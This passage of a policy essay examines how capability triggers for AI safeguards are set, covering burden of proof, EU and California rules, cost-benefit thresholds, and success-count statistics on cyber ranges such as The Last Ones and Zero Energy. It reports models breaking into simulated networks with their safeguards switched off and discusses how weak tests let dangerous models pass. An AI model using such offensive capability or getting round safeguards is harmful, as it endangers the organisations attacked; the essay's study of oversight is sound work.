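Vague wording can fail even when a company applies it in good faith. Anthropic also has an upper threshold for biology, which covers significant help to expert-backed teams trying to make weapons that could do more harm than any past catastrophe. In its April 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that "many models already" give significant help if the words are taken "at face value". It called this "a very literal reading" that did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic may well be right about the risk,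 but a trigger does not bind a company that can set aside its literal meaning. A regulator would do better to define the trigger as a result on a named test.

### Who carries the burden of proof

A trigger can require safeguards once tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, or it can require them unless tests rule that ability out. The choice matters when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is in biology.

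The leading companies have several times chosen the more cautious rule. In May 2025, Anthropic's tests could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower biology threshold, so the company provisionally treated the model as if it had and applied stricter safeguards. In August, OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its "High" threshold for biology, but treated the model as "High" anyway. In November, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its own biology threshold. The models and thresholds differ, so this does not show that Google DeepMind was less careful.

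The best argument for the cautious rule is that it gives companies an incentive to run stronger tests. If safeguards are required only when tests show danger, a company benefits from weak tests. A trial with ten people in each group, for instance, will rarely find a statistically significant effect even if the model helps a good deal. The cautious rule requires safeguards unless the company rules the danger out. A trial that small can't do that, so the company has a reason to pay for a larger one.

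The objection is that a company may never be able to rule the danger out. Anthropic kept its provisional finding for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI has continued to treat its leading models as "High" in biology. Safeguards adopted because of doubt about one model have become normal for all their leading models. That is tolerable if the safeguards only filter a narrow range of questions. Had the rule banned release instead, it would have kept most of the two companies' leading models off the market since mid-2025. A regulator can reasonably require stronger evidence of danger for a ban than for a filter.

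Anthropic's current policy calls for "a compelling argument" that a model does not significantly increase the chance that individuals or small teams cause catastrophic harm. This puts the burden of proof on the company. However, the policy no longer specifies in advance which tests would decide this, and Anthropic itself judges whether the argument is compelling.

Doubts about a model's hacking ability are easier to resolve, because testers can rerun cyber range tests in days. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on its upcoming Astra model in early August 2026 because it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still called the evidence preliminary. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September, less than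 a month after the pause began, that the model met the "Critical" threshold.

Meeting the "Critical" threshold meant that OpenAI needed stronger safeguards before releasing the model, but it did not prevent the release. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave only approved security professionals access to the version that refuses fewer hacking requests, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

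### What the law requires in Europe and California

The AI Act requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. They must also leave a safety margin in case their tests have understated the model's ability or users get round the safeguards.

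Under the code, a company may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must take steps such as withholding or restricting the model, adding safeguards and reassessing the risks. Before release, it must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The code therefore puts the burden of proof on the company, and it invokes the precautionary principle for risks that nobody can yet assess fully from the available data.

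The company still chooses the tiers, the size of the margin and the level of risk it will accept. It must estimate probability and severity, but a verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough. Two companies could therefore set different triggers for equally capable models and both comply. The AI Office can at least compare the triggers, because it receives each company's unredacted framework. In most cases, independent evaluators also get access under the code to the model version with the fewest safeguards, so they can test what someone could do after bypassing the safeguards.

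California's SB 53 leaves even more to the companies. Anterola and colleagues point out that it penalises a developer for breaking its own published framework, but not for missing a standard that applies to everyone. This rewards vague promises, because a prosecutor can check whether a company followed a framework that requires extra safeguards after two successes in ten runs, but has little to check if the framework says only that the company will respond to "meaningful uplift". The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a company deciding whether to spend $1 billion on safeguards would probably worry more about its reputation than about the fine.

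When each company writes its own triggers, one company can leave out a risk that another covers, as happened in April 2026. GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 runs. It met OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk, and OpenAI added safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview completed the range three times as often, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Anthropic could take precautions but no written trigger required them. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum for all companies. They think outsiders could already verify part of it, but that enforcing it would take a body that can demand audits and impose consequences. The EU's code or a successor to SB 53 might provide one.

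### Where to set the line

Suppose the regulator is unsure whether a model has a dangerous ability. Safeguards would cost *C* a year and, if the ability is present, avert an expected loss of *L* a year. They are worth requiring if the probability *p* that the ability is present satisfies:

p > C / L

Road authorities can use the same rule to decide when to salt. If salting costs $10,000 and ice would cause $100,000 in accident damage, they should salt whenever the chance of ice is above 10%.

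In Righetti's model, an AI that crosses two capability thresholds adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If each death is valued at a little over $8 million, the loss is about $100 billion a year. Suppose safeguards cost $1 billion and prevent all of this loss. They break even at a 1% chance that the AI has crossed both thresholds, so the regulator should require them unless it is at least 99% sure that the AI has not.

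The regulator's risk limit gives almost the same threshold, 1.1%, for a model that might be as dangerous as the AI in Righetti's scenario. The two rules agree here only because the safeguards cost $1 billion. If they cost $10 billion, the threshold would rise to 10% under the cost rule but stay at 1.1% under the risk limit.

The table shows how the line depends on both the cost and the loss.

| Loss averted per year | Safeguards cost $100 million | Safeguards cost $1 billion | Safeguards cost $10 billion |
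|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| $1 billion | 10% | 100% | never worthwhile |

If Righetti's figure is 100 times too high, the loss is $1 billion, and safeguards that cost $1 billion are not worth requiring even if the regulator is certain that the model has the ability. A capability trigger lets testers assess a model without estimating the chance of an attack. But whoever decides how sure to be that a model has the ability before requiring safeguards still needs that uncertain estimate.

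The rule depends on the average loss, so the regulator can set the line between 1% and 100%. If Righetti's figure is equally likely to be right or 100 times too high, the average loss is $50.5 billion and the line is at 2%. If there is only a 10% chance that the figure is right, the average is $10.9 billion and the line is at about 9%. The high estimate makes up most of the average in both cases, so even a sceptical regulator should act on a fairly small probability. But a regulator who gave the high estimate only a 1% chance would set the line at about 50%, and the regulator cannot tell from the record of attacks which of these weights is best.

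The rule can also show whether a test is worth running. Suppose 10 of every 100 models have the dangerous ability, and a test flags 80% of the models that have it and 20% of those that don't. It flags 8 dangerous models and 18 harmless ones, so a flagged model has a 31% chance of being dangerous. Of the 74 models it clears, 2 (2.7%) are dangerous. If the loss is $100 billion, the threshold is 1%, so the regulator should require safeguards even for models the test clears. If the loss is $1 billion, the regulator should not require safeguards even for flagged models. The test affects the decision only if the loss is between about $3 billion and $37 billion.

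Costs are easier to estimate than losses, though still not simple. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. For a company that spends $5 billion a year on the computing it monitors, that would be $1 billion a year. The regulator should also count the legitimate research that filters block or delay.

Safeguards rarely prevent the whole loss. If they prevent half of it, the threshold doubles from 1% to 2%. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues calculate that to keep the added harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. That figure depends on their illustrative inputs, and they do not claim that any existing system of vetted access achieves it.

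A company that set its own trigger might count only its own share of the loss. If it expected to pay for 1% of the damage, it would count $1 billion instead of $100 billion, and would never find $1 billion of safeguards worthwhile.

### How many successes are enough

A trigger based on a test also needs a statistical rule, because a model that succeeds in one run may fail in the next. In their July 2026 paper, Anterola and colleagues propose one for cyberattacks. Testers run the model on The Last Ones a preset number of times, limiting each run to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes). They then calculate a confidence interval for the success rate, using the standard Clopper–Pearson method. Stronger safeguards are due if the lower end of the interval is above zero.

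A single success is enough to fire this trigger, so the interval plays no part in the decision. If the model never succeeds, the lower end of the 95% interval is zero. If it succeeds once in *n* runs, the lower end is 1 − 0.975^(1/*n*), which is above zero however large *n* is. For one success in ten runs, it is 0.25%. Ten runs still leave the success rate very uncertain. For GPT-5.5's 2 successes in 10, the interval runs from 3% to 56%.

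Setting the trigger at one success is still defensible, because a model whose true success rate is zero will never succeed unless the testers make a scoring error or the range has a fault. Anterola and colleagues add that a threshold of any success is harder to dispute than one of, say, 5%, and that no model had completed the range before 2026. Low success rates also matter more for hacking than for most crimes, because attackers can often try again easily. At a success rate of 1%, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

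The weakness of the rule is that a model can pass by luck. The table shows how likely the trigger is to fire.

| True success rate | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

A company whose model succeeds 5% of the time would much prefer ten runs to a hundred. Anterola and colleagues want the number of runs fixed in advance but do not say what it should be. Their summary lists three models with no successes in 10 or 15 runs as having a success rate below 5%. Those runs alone are too few to establish this. The formula that gave an upper limit of 3.7% for 80 years without an attack gives 26% for ten runs without a success. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a success.

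The choice of rule also settles who carries the burden of proof. The next table applies three rules to results from The Last Ones.

| Rule for requiring safeguards | GPT-5.3 Codex (0 of 10) | GPT-5.5 (2 of 10) | Mythos Preview (6 of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval is above zero | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lower end of the interval is above 5% | No | No | Yes |
| Always, unless the 95% upper bound is below 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

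Under the rule in the bottom row, the company must show that success is rare, which it cannot do with ten runs. If the regulator requires 59 runs, that rule and the one in the top row give the same result, because both pass a model with no successes and fail a model with one. The regulator could therefore adopt the proposed trigger and make it properly cautious just by requiring 59 runs. At a few hundred dollars each, the runs would cost a small fraction of what the safeguards cost.

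Setting a token limit involves a similar choice. A fixed limit makes results comparable, but a model that fails at 100 million tokens may succeed for an attacker who pays for more.

The paper also describes a trigger for biology that nobody can use yet. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a computer would combine their estimates in many simulations. The trigger would fire if the 90th percentile of the results was above a level set in advance. If that level were a doubling of the attacker's chance of success, a 10% probability of a larger increase would be enough. Only help at the stages that depend on materials and practical skill would count, because models already do so well on planning questions that a trigger based on those questions would fire for every model. The expert estimates for the practical stages do not exist. If a panel produced them,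 its members would probably disagree as widely as earlier panels did, and the 90th percentile would depend heavily on the estimates of the most worried members.

For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger based on observed results instead of tests. It would fire if a model sped up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. This requires no estimate of harm, but the field would have made at least fifteen months' worth of normal progress by the time the trigger fired. A trigger of this kind would not help prevent a mass-casualty attack, because it would fire only after the attack had happened.

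### When models outgrow the test

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, and took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no weak route planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9 reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin, 2026).

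The result does not show that the public versions could do the same to a real company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. But AISI considers the results a minimum estimate of what the models can do, and says they support OpenAI's "Critical" rating.

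The test was intended to last, but its success rates did not separate the best models even the first time anyone used it, which is a problem for a regulator. Eleven successes in 11 runs and 12 in 12 show only that both models' success rates are probably above about 75%. The models still differ in time and cost. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A regulator could therefore keep using a solved range for a while by basing a higher trigger on the cost of a success, which also matters to attackers.

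Tests of models' hacking ability now become outdated quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, task length grows about sixfold in a year.

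The EU's code requires companies to review their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework no longer works. With sixfold growth between reviews, the yearly deadline is only a fallback. Linking test renewal to results would be safer, for example by starting work on a harder test as soon as any model succeeds in a tenth of its runs. Governments that write particular tests into their standards face the same problem. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) described models surpassing existing benchmarks in July, weeks before a US deadline for new testing standards.

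There will still be periods when models have solved the hardest test and nobody has finished the next one. If safeguards are required only when a test shows danger, a company can keep releasing more capable models without adding any until the new test is ready. Putting the burden of proof on the company, so that the next level of safeguards applies unless a test rules out the danger, covers this period and gives the company a reason to help build the test. Companies and the AI Office also get some time to prepare from the code's requirement to define a tier that no current model has reached and estimate when one will reach it.

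Renewal also gives companies a chance to weaken a trigger. If a harder range replaces The Last Ones, a model that would have needed safeguards in April may need none in December, although it is just as dangerous. The regulator can prevent this by adding the harder test as a higher tier and leaving the old trigger in force. If every leading model then reaches the lower tier, that tier's safeguards become standard for all of them. The regulator should drop those safeguards only on evidence that the ability does less harm than expected, or that defenders can now counter it.
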